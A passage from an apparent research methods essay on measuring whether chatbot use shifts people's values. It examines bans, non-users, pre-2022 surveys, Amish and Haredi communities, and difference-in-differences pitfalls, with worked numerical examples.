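If scores have an SD of 15 points, that is about 0.01 SD. Detecting it would take roughly 150,000 people in Italy and as many elsewhere, even if the two populations were otherwise identical. Most Italians had never used ChatGPT, which was four months old, and those who had could switch to another chatbot or disguise their location. The ban also removed access that people already had, so any earlier drift might have persisted during the ban.

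### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest US school districts restricted AI in September 2026. According to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026), New York City announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. If the restrictions last, they could create a much longer gap in access than Italy's.

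The reason access differs is a more serious problem. School districts answer to parents and voters, so districts where people worry about AI are more likely to restrict it. Those worries may be connected with values such as independence or tradition, and with how parents raise their children.

The gap in exposure may also be small. A district can control its own computers and lessons, but a 13-year-old can still ask a chatbot for help on a phone after school. A comparison with other districts would therefore measure the effect of AI in the classroom on children who can mostly use it elsewhere. Surveys would have to ask about use at home, and a ban gives pupils a reason to hide it.

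New York's rule has one useful feature, which is that it stops at the end of middle school. Researchers could compare how younger and older students change there, then do the same in a city without a ban. Suppose that over a year some value rises by 1 point among New York's middle-school students and by 3 among its high-school students, while in the other city the figures are 2 and 3. The estimated effect of the ban is

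(1 − 3) − (2 − 3) = −1 point

This removes the effect of anything that influenced all New York students equally, and any difference between the age groups that is the same in both cities. It doesn't remove the effect of a change limited to New York's younger students, such as a new middle-school curriculum. The ban also stops applying to students when they reach high school, so an eighth-grader provides at most one year of contrast. A child who started school in 2026 could provide eight or nine, but young children can't answer most values questionnaires.

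Two districts are also too few to show whether Los Angeles's moratorium or something else about the city caused any difference, however many students are surveyed. Comparing schools just inside the district's boundary with schools just outside would help, since families on both sides share the same local news and job market. If more districts adopt bans at different dates, researchers could pool their data, as they did with the colleges that got Facebook at different times. They would need survey answers from before each ban, which for New York and Los Angeles now means finding an older student survey that happened to include suitable questions.

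### Countries where major services are unavailable

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, Russia or Iran. These gaps have lasted for years and cover whole societies, so they could in principle reveal effects that comparisons within a country miss.

In practice, regional differences in access to chatbots have political causes. Governments that censor foreign websites also influence what people read, learn and feel safe telling an interviewer. Russia has been at war since before ChatGPT was released, and war can change how much people value security or tradition. If Russians' values diverged from Poles' after 2022, researchers would have little hope of isolating the effect of chatbots.

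These populations also have access to AI. China has its own widely used chatbots, including ByteDance's Doubao, so comparing Chinese users with Americans would at best compare two families of models, as the East German studies compared two kinds of television. Some people also get round the restrictions, as some WildChat users may have done.

A company's delay in entering a market can be a cleaner source of regional differences in access. Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to the public in the United States and Britain in July 2023, but in the European Union only in May 2024. People in the EU could use ChatGPT throughout, however, so comparing these regions during the delay could only measure the effect of adding one more chatbot.

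No published study appears to have used any of these gaps, or the Italian ban, to estimate a change in values. Countries without service may become more useful for this if they gain it. Surveying values now in two neighbouring countries that both lack the major chatbots would provide a baseline. If a company later entered one of them for commercial reasons, the other could serve as a comparison population until it also gained access.

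## People who choose not to use AI

Even where the major chatbots are freely available, many people don't use them. These non-users live under the same government as users and follow much the same news, so comparing the two groups avoids the worst problem with comparing countries. But whether people use AI depends on their circumstances and opinions, which may also affect how their values change.

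### Who the non-users are

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, profile the half of US adults who said in Pew's February survey that they never use a chatbot. For education, the best US figures come from a Census Bureau survey of June 2025, which Ford and Ford (2026) analysed in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* The European Union's statistics office published similar data in *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (Eurostat, 2026). The surveys define non-use differently, but all of them find more of it among older people, and the two that cover education find more of it among people with less schooling:

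| Survey | Definition of non-use | All | Youngest group | Oldest group | Most educated | Least educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, US, 2026 | Never uses a chatbot | 51% | 34% | 77% | – | – |
| Census Bureau, US, 2025 | Nobody in the household used AI in the past two months | 43% | 31% | 63% | 20% | 58% |
| Eurostat, EU, 2025 | No generative AI in the past three months | 67% | 36% | 93% | 51% | 78% |

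Politics makes little difference to whether people use chatbots. In *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the full report on the Pew survey, 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used them. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites earlier research linking conservatism with distrust of AI, but people who distrust AI don't necessarily avoid it. Adults under 30, for example, are the most likely to use chatbots and also the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

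The evidence on religion is limited and mixed. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* cites one study in which thinking about God made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendations, and another, of 68 nations, suggesting that exposure to automation may reduce religious belief. If non-users were more religious than users, their faith might have kept them away from AI, or AI might have weakened users' faith.

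Findings on personality are mixed as well. *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants* (2026) tabulates studies of openness to experience, the trait closest to Schwartz's openness-to-change values. Some of these studies linked openness to more use of ChatGPT or a better opinion of it, but others did not. *Understanding University Students' Use of Generative AI* (2025) cites one study in which agreeable students considered AI less useful and another in which they viewed it more favourably. Researchers would do better to measure these traits in their own samples than to assume that non-users have a typical personality.

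People who don't use chatbots may still be exposed to AI. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, while 49% used chatbots. So at least 11% of adults, or more than a fifth of those who don't use chatbots, read the summaries.

### Refusing AI, or just not using it

Some people reject AI on principle, while others don't know how to use it or have never seen a reason to. This difference matters for a study of values because refusing on principle expresses a person's values, while never having needed a chatbot may not.

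In the Pew survey, 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% concern about personal information, 45% distrust of the answers, and 29% not knowing how to use chatbots. Respondents could name several reasons. Eurostat asked for the main reason, and 64% said they didn't need AI, 14% weren't sure how to use it, 9% hadn't known about it, and 7% named privacy or security. When Spain's statistics office, INE, allowed several answers, 43.8% of non-users mentioned privacy or security. A researcher who counts everyone worried about privacy as a refuser could therefore find few refusers or many, depending on the question.

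Asking about refusal directly is better. The Census Bureau asked whether people had actively opted out of using AI, and 32% of the non-users who answered yes or no said yes. Ford and Ford left out those who weren't sure. If none of them had opted out, the share would be about a quarter. Age, education and income strongly predict who uses AI, but among non-users they barely predict who has opted out, except that people aged 70 or over were less likely to have done so. Women were 7.5 percentage points more likely than men to have opted out, and people who worked from home were about 10 points more likely than those who didn't.

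In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) classified 59.5% of 373 non-users in Italy as staying away deliberately and 40.5% as lacking knowledge or skill. Respondents volunteered after seeing the survey in newspapers, on social media or in messaging groups, and more than half of the non-users were graduates, so the split may be quite different in Italy as a whole.

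People who refuse to use AI don't all share the same values. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), scientists who write code gave ethical reasons for avoiding AI, citing the environment 25 times and the practices of AI companies, such as how they train their models, 24 times. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) describes a small group of queer artists, most of whom never used generative AI and disliked it. These people probably have little in common with someone who avoids chatbots out of attachment to older ways of doing things. Averaging all their answers to a values questionnaire could make the group look ordinary even though few of its members are.

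### How self-selection biases the comparison

Suppose people who care about nature avoid AI because data centres use a lot of electricity. A single survey would then find that users care less about nature than non-users, which could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Difference-in-differences can remove a constant gap between the groups, but it doesn't help if people's values change first and their AI use follows. Someone who becomes more worried about the climate may give up chatbots for that reason, and the data will show their concern for nature rising as their AI use falls.

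A third factor can also change both AI use and values. A student who starts university may begin using a chatbot for essays in the same month they leave home and meet people with different views. Someone who retires may stop using the AI tools at their office and start spending more time with grandchildren. In both cases AI use and values change together, but AI may have had no part in the change in values.

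Even if nothing in people's lives changes, the parallel-trends assumption may fail because of age alone. In the Pew survey, 63% of adults under 50 used chatbots, compared with about a third of older adults. Take 100 younger and 100 older people with these rates of use, and suppose that over several years a tradition score falls by 4 points among the younger people and by 1 point among the older ones, whether or not they use AI:

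users' average fall = (63 × 4 + 33 × 1) ÷ 96 ≈ 3.0 points

non-users' average fall = (37 × 4 + 67 × 1) ÷ 104 ≈ 2.1 points

Difference-in-differences would attribute a fall of 0.9 points to AI, even though AI had no effect. Comparing users and non-users of the same age would remove this error, but differences in education, occupation and religion could each cause another.

### When people leave the non-user group

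The non-user group is also shrinking quickly. Pew Research Center found that the share of US adults using chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. The real increase may have been larger, because the 2024 question asked whether people had ever used a chatbot and so counted those who had stopped. The share of people who never use AI at work fell from 58% to 45% between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

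These departures can make the group's average change when no individual has changed. Suppose 500 non-users average 60 on a tradition score. Over the next two years 300 of them, whose average is 56, start using AI. The remaining 200 must then average

(500 × 60 − 300 × 56) ÷ 200 = 66

Two surveys of current non-users would show a rise of 6 points. The users' average changes too. If there were 500 users to begin with, averaging 50, the 300 newcomers raise it:

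| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 500 people, average 60 | 200 people, average 66 |
| Users | 500 people, average 50 | 800 people, average 52.25 |
| Everyone | 1,000 people, average 55 | 1,000 people, average 55 |

Both groups appear to have become more traditional, although the population as a whole has stayed at 55. Difference-in-differences gives

(52.25 − 50) − (66 − 60) = −3.75 points

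so AI seems to have made people less traditional when it has done nothing.

Researchers can remove this error by surveying the same people twice and keeping them in their original groups. The 500 original non-users still average 60 and the 500 original users still average 50, so the estimated effect is zero.

The drawback is that most of the original non-users now have some exposure. Suppose AI lowers the score by 2 points for each year of use, and the 300 adopters all start after one year. Over the two years, the original users' scores fall by 4 points. The original non-users' scores fall by an average of 300 × 2 ÷ 500 = 1.2 points, so the estimated effect is −2.8 points instead of −4.

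Researchers could instead follow only the 200 people who never adopted AI, whose average does not fall in this example. This restores the full contrast, but it defines the group by something that happened after the study began. People who were becoming more attached to tradition may have been more likely to avoid AI, in which case the values of these 200 would have changed differently from everyone else's even without AI. It makes sense to report both estimates. If they differ by more than the adopters' exposure can explain, selective adoption is a likely reason.

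When a survey questions new people each time, as most national surveys do, researchers can't keep respondents in their original groups. They can instead ask respondents when they first used a chatbot and group them by whether they started before a fixed date. This relies on memory, but people probably remember roughly when they started better than how many hours they have spent using chatbots since.

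### Making the two groups more alike

The obvious remedy for age and education is to match each user with a non-user of the same age, education, occupation and so on. Weighting does much the same for a whole sample. Researchers first estimate each person's probability p of using AI from characteristics measured at the start, and then count each non-user

p ÷ (1 − p)

times. A young graduate with p = 0.8 counts four times, and a retired person with p = 0.25 counts a third of a time. After weighting, the non-users should resemble the users on every characteristic that went into the estimate.

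Where non-users are scarce, the comparison depends heavily on a few unusual people. A 25-year-old software developer who never uses AI stands in for many developers who do, and probably has a strong reason for abstaining. Cheap online samples can contain even fewer non-users. Enock and Margetts (2026) recruited 2,002 adults through Prolific for *Large Language Models in the UK*, to represent the country by age, gender and region. Of these, 92.7% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite. That leaves fewer than 150 people who said they had never used one or weren't sure. Since 89% of the full sample rated their own digital skills as good or very good, these people may not resemble non-users in general.

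Matching people on their starting values seems an obvious improvement, but regression to the mean can then create a difference of its own. Suppose users average 50 on tradition and non-users 60, and researchers pair users and non-users who all scored 55. If 80% of the variation in scores within each group is stable and the rest is noise, then at the next survey these people will average

users: 50 + 0.8 × 5 = 54

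non-users: 60 − 0.8 × 5 = 56

A 2-point gap has opened between two perfectly matched groups, even though nobody's values have changed. Averaging several earlier surveys before matching reduces the noise and shrinks the gap.

Matching and weighting can only balance traits that researchers have measured. Two 40-year-old women with the same degree, job and income may still differ in how much they distrust large companies, and that may be why only one of them uses a chatbot.

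### Following the same person through a change in use

Comparing people's values before and after they start using AI deals with some of these hidden differences. If someone's upbringing made them more traditional than other people by the same amount throughout, it can't explain a shift in their values. Something else that changed at about the same time still could, such as a new job that came with a Copilot licence.

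People who will adopt AI in a year or two are a better comparison for this year's adopters than people who never will, because they too turn out to be willing to use it. As in a staged rollout, this comparison can measure effects only until the later group starts using AI. But here people choose when to start, so the comparison still requires the assumption that the two groups' values would have followed parallel trends without AI.

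Within-person comparisons rely on people whose AI use changes, so someone who has used chatbots daily since 2023, or has never used one, contributes little. Quitting also does not simply reverse the effects of starting, as the trial of X's feed algorithm showed for social media.

### Testing for differences nobody measured

A negative control is an outcome that AI could not have affected but that would reveal the same hidden differences between the groups. For values, the most convincing one is earlier change in those values, which researchers also use to check for parallel trends. If a panel study surveyed people in 2018 and 2021, researchers can compare how values changed between those years among people who now use AI and people who don't. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, so any difference must have another cause. If tradition scores fell 2 points more among future users in that period, a 3-point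 difference over a similar period since 2022 looks much less like an effect of AI.

Subtracting the 2 from the 3 and attributing the remaining point to AI assumes that the hidden differences had equally strong effects in both periods. It is safer to calculate a range of possible effects with Rambachan and Roth's method.

Other outcomes are harder to find, because people can discuss almost anything with a chatbot. A different technology may serve instead, such as smartwatches, which Pew's survey asked about and 37% of adults own. Wearing a smartwatch probably doesn't weaken anyone's attachment to tradition. So if the values of smartwatch owners who don't use AI move away from those of other non-users in the same direction as AI users' values do, a general liking for new gadgets, or whatever goes with it, may explain both results.

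Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unmeasured difference would have to be to explain the result. In the simplest version, the error it causes is

(share of one group with the trait − share of the other) × the trait's effect on value change

Suppose tradition scores fell 3 points more among users than among non-users, and nobody recorded whether people belonged to a close religious congregation. If 50% of non-users and 30% of users belong to one, and members' scores fall 5 points less than other people's, congregations account for

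(0.50 − 0.30) × 5 = 1 point

of the difference. To account for all 3 points, membership would have to slow the fall by 15 points, which is a full standard deviation if scores have an SD of 15. Few traits are likely to have such a large effect over a few years.

The calculation can't show whether such a trait exists, and several weaker traits could together have the same effect. The result is most useful when compared with the effects of traits that researchers did measure. If adjusting for age alone changes the estimate by a point, it is easy to imagine two or three unmeasured traits that would each change it by as much in the same direction.

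### Who is left after a year

Following the same people solves the problem of changing groups, but only if they can be surveyed again. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439, or 37%, took part the second time. A long-term comparison of the values of users and non-users would have the same problem, although this study measured well-being and included only people who used Character.AI at the start.

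Most of the dropout had no obvious connection to the study. Zhang and colleagues had recruited through Prolific, where about 60% of the original participants were no longer active, and nearly everyone they could still contact took part. But the people who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start, had lower well-being, and were more often single than those who didn't. The odds of returning were 37% lower for each SD increase in intensity of chatbot use and 27% lower for each SD increase in well-being. Comparing the average well-being of all 1,182 people at the start with that of the 439 at the end would therefore suggest a decline even if nobody had become less happy.

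Among the 439 people, those who engaged more with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being, after adjustment for their earlier well-being. Because the study had two surveys and no random assignment, loneliness could as easily have caused the heavier use as resulted from it.

For value drift, dropout adds a second selection problem to the first, because people choose whether to use AI and then whether to stay in the study. Suppose AI lowers a tradition score by 6 points in half of a group of users and by nothing in the other half, so the true average is −3. If 20% of the people who changed return for the second survey and 54% of the others do, overall retention is 37%, as in the Character.AI panel. The average change among those who return is

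(0.20 × −6 + 0.54 × 0) ÷ (0.20 + 0.54) ≈ −1.6 points

Nearly half of the effect is lost. Adjusting for the two halves' starting characteristics cannot recover it if they looked the same at the start.

Zhang and colleagues used the Heckman correction, which tries to deal with this. It first estimates each person's chance of returning from what the first survey recorded. Someone who returned despite a low estimated chance probably had some unrecorded reason to return, and that reason may be connected with the outcome. The method then calculates each person's inverse Mills ratio, a number that is larger for people who were less likely to return. A person with an 80% chance gets about 0.35, and a person with a 37% chance gets about 1.02. Researchers add this number to the main analysis to estimate how far the unrecorded reasons have distorted the result and remove the distortion.

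The correction works only if the model describes those unrecorded reasons correctly. The standard version assumes that they and the unrecorded influences on the outcome jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, which nobody can check for the people who left. To be convincing, the correction also needs a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. In the Character.AI study, the best candidate was the number of tasks each person had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted who came back. But people who do many paid online tasks may also spend more time alone, and time with other people was one of the study's outcomes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can't eliminate bias from unobserved factors.

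Preventing dropout is more reliable than correcting for it. A multi-year study should collect phone numbers and postal addresses and not depend on one recruitment platform. It can also pick a random sample of dropouts and spend heavily on reaching them, through home visits or larger payments. If most of that sample answers, researchers can see how the dropouts' values have changed without assuming a bell curve.

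### When non-users still make a useful comparison

Non-users are most useful when their reasons for not using AI have little to do with their values. Ford and Ford cite a survey of 100,000 Danish workers in which employers' restrictions were among the main barriers to using ChatGPT. A bank clerk whose employer blocks chatbots is probably much more like a clerk at a bank that allows them than like someone who refuses to use AI on principle. But the clerk can still use AI at home, and people choose their employers, so researchers would need to ask about home use and why people chose their employer. Collective rules, such as those of some religious communities, raise different problems from individual choices.

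The timing of the data matters as much as people's reasons for not using AI. A panel that began well before 2022 is far more useful than a new study, whose first survey would come after many users have had years of exposure.

Researchers can also use non-users to test sweeping claims, even when non-users differ too much from users to give a precise estimate. If support for some traditional value has fallen by 8 points among users since 2022 and by 7 among people who have never used a chatbot, direct use is unlikely to be the main cause, though AI may still have influenced the non-users through other people. Direct use could have caused most of the decline among users only if something else lowered support among non-users by almost as much while hardly affecting users.

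The variety of reasons for not using AI can help researchers. They can compare users separately with people who refuse for environmental reasons, people who want to keep to familiar ways, people who never learned how and people whose employers forbid it. Each comparison has its own bias, and these biases probably aren't all in the same direction. If users have moved 3 points relative to each of the four groups, a hidden difference could explain this only if it distorted four dissimilar comparisons by about the same amount. If the estimates range from −5 to +2, the reasons for not using AI are probably affecting the results, and pooling the non-users would have hidden the problem.

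## Earlier generations and communities that keep AI out

People who refuse AI in 2026 still live among people who use it. Researchers who want a population less influenced by AI can use surveys conducted before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, or study religious communities whose shared rules restrict technology.

### Surveys and texts from before chatbots

ChatGPT did not exist when people answered the European Social Survey in 2016, so it cannot have affected their answers, even indirectly through people they knew. No survey started today can rule out that influence. Many of the 2016 respondents did use search engines and social media feeds, which already used AI, so their answers are a baseline for measuring the effects of chatbots but not of AI in general.

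Researchers can't add questions to an old survey, so the 2016 data probably can't help them learn whether people still see a point in writing a poem themselves, or whether they would take moral advice from a machine. Asking people today what they thought in 2016 is a poor substitute, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. The old answers also show what people valued then, which may differ from what they would value today if chatbots had never arrived.

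Old texts cover more subjects than old surveys do. *Writing in Symbiosis* (Doshi and Li, 2025) compares what 2,100 people wrote on public servers of the chat platform Discord before and after ChatGPT's release. Doshi and Li trained a small language model, GPT-2, only on text from before 2022, then measured how much harder each text was for GPT-2 to predict than for a newer model, Llama 3. A large gap suggests a style typical of the chatbot era.

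The gap was largest for 370 authors and low or negative for 442. Another 866 were in between and wrote more about AI than before. The method did not classify the rest. The average gap on Discord rose by 23% in early 2023 and later fell to 18% below its peak, perhaps because people had begun to avoid sounding like a chatbot.

Doshi and Li adjusted for topic, but a newer model may also be better at predicting recent slang that has nothing to do with AI. Their study also measures style, and someone can pick up a chatbot's phrasing without picking up its priorities. A study of values could instead track how often the same authors justify a decision by duty or by self-interest. Like surveys, it would have to account for people who now let a chatbot write for them.

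### Age, period and cohort

Comparing people of the same age in old and new surveys does not isolate the effect of AI, because 20-year-olds in 2016 and 2026 differ in much more than their access to chatbots. Those surveyed in 2026 were about 14 when the pandemic closed their schools. They spent their teens with TikTok and came of age after a surge in prices and the Russian invasion of Ukraine.

Adding other age groups doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two surveys score how much people value independence:

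| | Aged 20 | Aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed in 2016 | 50 (born 1996) | 47 (born 1986) |
| Surveyed in 2026 | 56 (born 2006) | 53 (born 1996) |

Three kinds of influence could produce these scores. An age effect comes from growing older, a period effect from events that change everyone at the time, and a cohort effect from having grown up in particular years. Two different explanations fit all four scores exactly. In the first, a period effect raised everyone's score by 6 points between the surveys, while aging from 20 to 30 lowers a person's score by 3. In the second, there was no period effect. Aging from 20 to 30 raises a person's score by 3 points, and each generation starts 6 points above the one born ten years earlier.

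This happens because age equals survey year minus birth year. Suppose that

score = constant + a × age + p × survey year + c × birth year

Add any number k to a and to c, and subtract it from p. The predicted scores change by

k × (age − survey year + birth year) = 0

so no data can show which version is right. Larger samples don't help. Nor does following the same individuals, who get a year older with every year that passes.

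Researchers have to add an assumption to choose between the explanations. If they assume that ageing from 20 to 30 has no effect on this value, the table implies period and cohort effects of 3 points each. A different assumption about ageing would give a different answer.

Sudden changes are easier to interpret, because only the linear parts of age, period and cohort effects can be exchanged for one another. If scores rise steadily for 20 years and then jump in every age group after 2022, ageing can't explain the jump, because people still age at the same rate. But the jump would still be the combined effect of everything new in those years, including AI. AI's influence might also appear mostly as a cohort effect, if it changes people who grow up with chatbots more than it changes their parents.

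### Projecting the earlier trend forward

Researchers can also extend the trend from before chatbots and measure how far people have departed from it. If a survey score was 50 in 2010, 52 in 2014, 54 in 2018 and 56 in early 2022, a straight line predicts 58 for 2026. If the actual score in 2026 is 61, it is 3 points above the trend.

To attribute those 3 points to AI, researchers have to assume that the trend would have continued at the same pace and that nothing else disturbed it. But if support for a view grew from 40% to 70% in 12 years, the same pace would bring it to 100% after another 12, so growth has to slow at some point. If it happened to slow in 2023, it would look as if AI had turned people against the view.

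Researchers can test the method on years before ChatGPT existed. They hide the 2014 result, predict it from earlier surveys and record the error, then repeat this for other years and countries. If four predictions missed by 1, −2, 4 and −3 points, the average miss was 2.5 points, so a 3-point departure from the prediction in 2026 would not be unusual. If none missed by more than half a point, a 3-point departure would need an explanation, though the cause could be something other than AI.

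The last surveys before ChatGPT are a weak point for this method because they date from the pandemic. The US General Social Survey, for example, switched in 2021 from mostly face-to-face interviews to mostly online questionnaires. People may answer differently without an interviewer present, which threatens measurement invariance at the point where the projection begins.

### Amish and ultra-Orthodox rules, and what people do

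A present-day community without AI could, at least in principle, show how people without AI would have responded to the events since 2022, which old surveys can't do.

The Amish, a Protestant group living mainly in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana, have no single policy on technology. According to Amish America's *Six Examples of Amish Church Rules*, each church has its own rules, usually unwritten, which its members review twice a year. New York Magazine's Daily Intelligencer describes one Old Order church in Holmes County, Ohio, that forbids smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, solar electricity and internet access through a religious filter.

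These rules limit AI use without preventing it. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes a 21-year-old, whose church bans smartphones, calling ChatGPT's phone number from his flip phone to research an excavating machine. Such use seems rare. The historian Marcus Yoder estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. That would be under 5% of the community, or fewer than 2,000 of about 40,000 people. Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* reports that the men interviewed go online almost entirely at work.

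Some ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Jewish leaders have made rules specifically about AI. The news agency JTA reported that rabbis of the Skver Hasidic movement banned it in 2023. In June of that year, 25 prominent Haredi rabbis signed a ban on chatbots, according to the journal Sapir. In early 2026 the Gur movement banned any dialogue with AI, even for work, but allowed supervised tools such as image generators, according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence*. But Byron (2026) points out in *The Jewish Case Against AI* that traditionalist Orthodox Judaism has no central authority, and that some Haredi groups mocked an attempt by rabbis in Lakewood, New Jersey, to restrict AI.

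Many Haredim use AI anyway. Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, quotes a man from a very conservative community in Israel who says that everyone there consults ChatGPT. At a computer centre in Bnei Brak with strict content filtering, a journalist got an AI model to discuss sexuality, the existence of God and military service within minutes. Interviews and a journalist's test can't show how common such use is. NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026) cites an informal 2025 poll in which 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the US used AI every week. Such a poll may mostly reach people who are already online, so the true figure could be much lower.

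Haredi resistance to the internet is a precedent for keeping AI out. In 2012, about 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis condemn the internet. According to Keene (*These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*), the original aim was a total ban, but filtering became the compromise. By 2021, two-thirds of Haredi Israelis were online, more than twice the share in 2008 (Wrobel, 2021, *Internet Use Among Haredi Jews in Israel More Than Doubled Since 2008*).

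Haredi communities may still have less exposure to AI than the rest of Israel, where CTech reports that 88% of the public used ChatGPT in May 2026. But researchers would have to measure that exposure rather than infer it from their rules. The Amish of Holmes County probably have much less exposure to AI, but they also differ more from the mainstream in other ways, such as having no cars, televisions or computers at home.

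### Populations that differed before they separated

The Amish and the Haredim lived apart from the societies around them long before chatbots existed, largely because of their beliefs. If Amish people value tradition more than other Americans do, that difference does not show how much other Americans would value tradition without AI.

Even a division that looks accidental can separate populations that already differed. Researchers have often compared East with West Germans to learn what four decades of communism did to people's attitudes. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, argue that this was not a clean natural experiment. The border did not mark where the armies happened to stop in 1945. The Allies had agreed on it in 1944, and it mostly followed old state and provincial boundaries. The two sides already differed:

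| | Later West Germany | Later East Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar share of the workforce, 1925 | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| Vote for left-wing parties, December 1924 | 25.4% | 40.6% |
| Protestant share of the population, 1925 | 49% | 91% |
| Communions taken per 100 Protestants, 1900–1910 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| Women in the labour force, 1925 | 32.5% | 38.5% |

Comparing close neighbours reduced some of these differences but did not remove them. Among the 59 counties that touched the later border, the blue-collar share was still 7.3 percentage points higher on the eastern side.

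The war and occupation then affected the two sides unequally. East Germans paid 1,065 Reichsmarks per person in reparations, while West Germans paid 23. About a fifth of the East's population moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Of these migrants, 60.8% had more than basic schooling, compared with 39.2% of local West Germans. The migrants also joined the western comparison group, so their move changed both populations.

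Becker and colleagues allow that communism may have had an effect. Decades after reunification, East Germans still expected higher inflation than West Germans. A prewar difference is unlikely to explain this, because East Germany's official inflation rate had been zero. But low church attendance or support for a large state may partly predate communism. Researchers studying AI's effect on values therefore need to know how a community's values compared with its neighbours' before chatbots, what else has since affected only one of the groups, and who has left the community.

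### Using changes instead of levels

Changes in a restrictive community's beliefs are more informative than their levels, but only if researchers also know how the community was changing before 2022. Suppose a tradition score falls by 5 points more in the wider society than in the community between 2022 and 2026. If it had already fallen by 3 points more there between 2018 and 2022, AI probably doesn't explain most of the 5-point difference. It may not explain the rest either, since a community without smartphones also missed whatever else changed on social media after 2022. If the score instead began to fall faster in both populations by a similar amount, a shared cause would be more likely than direct use of AI.

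If the members whom AI changes most are also the ones who leave a community, a survey of those who remain will miss much of the effect, so researchers have to follow leavers too. Spiriton interviewed Malki, a 21-year-old who had grown up in an insular Hasidic community and used AI to think through leaving it.

Opposition to AI may also change a community's values. The Lakewood rabbis planned a day of fasting against AI and, as Keene reports, defended the religious worth of toiling over sacred texts. If such campaigns lead people to value effort more, the community no longer shows what would have happened without AI, even if nobody there uses it.

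Comparing similar communities with different access to AI would avoid some of these problems. Two neighbouring Amish churches may share a dialect, a faith and a local economy, and one may permit an AI tool a few years before the other. Researchers could date the change from the churches' regular reviews of their rules. But the church that permits the tool first may already have been changing faster, so researchers would still need surveys of both churches from before the tool was permitted.

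The contrast between telephone services depends less on each congregation's outlook. In Israel, a rabbis' committee can block numbers on approved phones, while the United States has no equivalent, according to Israel National News' *Rabbis in Lakewood warn of AI addiction*. However, Israeli and American Haredim live under different governments, and only the Israelis face a dispute over conscription.

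Aside from researchers' obligations to an isolated community, collecting the data would be slow because online panels won't reach people without computers. Rivka Neriya-Ben Shahar, who compared Amish and ultra-Orthodox communities for a 2024 book, has visited the Amish more than 100 times since 2011, according to The Times of Israel's *After years studying Haredi Jews, Israeli researcher feels at home*.

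### A model of how separate groups preserve variety

Separate groups are also of theoretical interest because they may preserve ways of doing things that would disappear if everyone learned from everyone else. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) explores this in a simulation, which models cultural skills such as writing rather than values.

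In each generation, people try to copy the most skilled person they can find, whose skill is z. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or experiment. The model has two settings, α for the typical shortfall and β for how widely results vary. With N learners, the expected results are

average learner = z − α + 0.58 × β

best learner = z − α + β × (0.58 + ln N)

The simulation assumes that AI reduces both the shortfall and the variety. Light users, who take suggestions but do most of the work themselves, lose little variety. Heavy users, who let AI produce most of the output, lose more. With 1,000 learners, illustrative starting values of α = 5 and β = 1, and the reductions from one of the paper's simulations, the results are:

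| | α | β | Average learner | Best learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 1 | z − 4.4 | z + 2.5 |
| Light use | 4 | 0.95 | z − 3.5 | z + 3.1 |
| Heavy use | 2.5 | 0.5 | z − 2.2 | z + 1.2 |

Heavy AI users do best on average, so other people imitate them. But the next generation learns from the best person, and the best person in a group of light users does better than the best in a group of heavy users. In a mixed population, heavy use took over, even though it slowed long-term progress.

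Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. One started without AI, one with a few light users and one with a few heavy users. When 85% of interactions were reserved for members of the same group, the group with light users had time to gain an advantage, and light use spread to the others. Under other settings, this happened reliably only when that share was above about 90%.

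Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical validation, and it is not evidence that AI has changed anyone's values. The model's boundaries delay the spread of AI but don't stop it. In the simulation where light use became dominant, it eventually did so even in the group that had started without AI, so that group could have served as an unexposed comparison only for a limited time.

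## Comparing heavier and lighter users when nobody is unexposed

If AI reaches even the groups that tried to keep it out, researchers will have no unexposed population to study, but they can still compare people who use AI a lot with people who use it a little.

Comparing heavier and lighter users can help even while some people remain unexposed, because those people may be too unusual to represent everyone else. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) discusses a similar problem with US hospitals. In 1983 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, stopped subsidising hospitals' labour costs, so hospitals with more Medicare patients lost more. About 15% of hospitals lost nothing, but they served people whom Medicare doesn't cover, such as children. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Amy Finkelstein saw an advantage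 in comparing hospitals with many Medicare patients to those with fewer, since these probably had more in common.

### Thresholds, saturation and reversals

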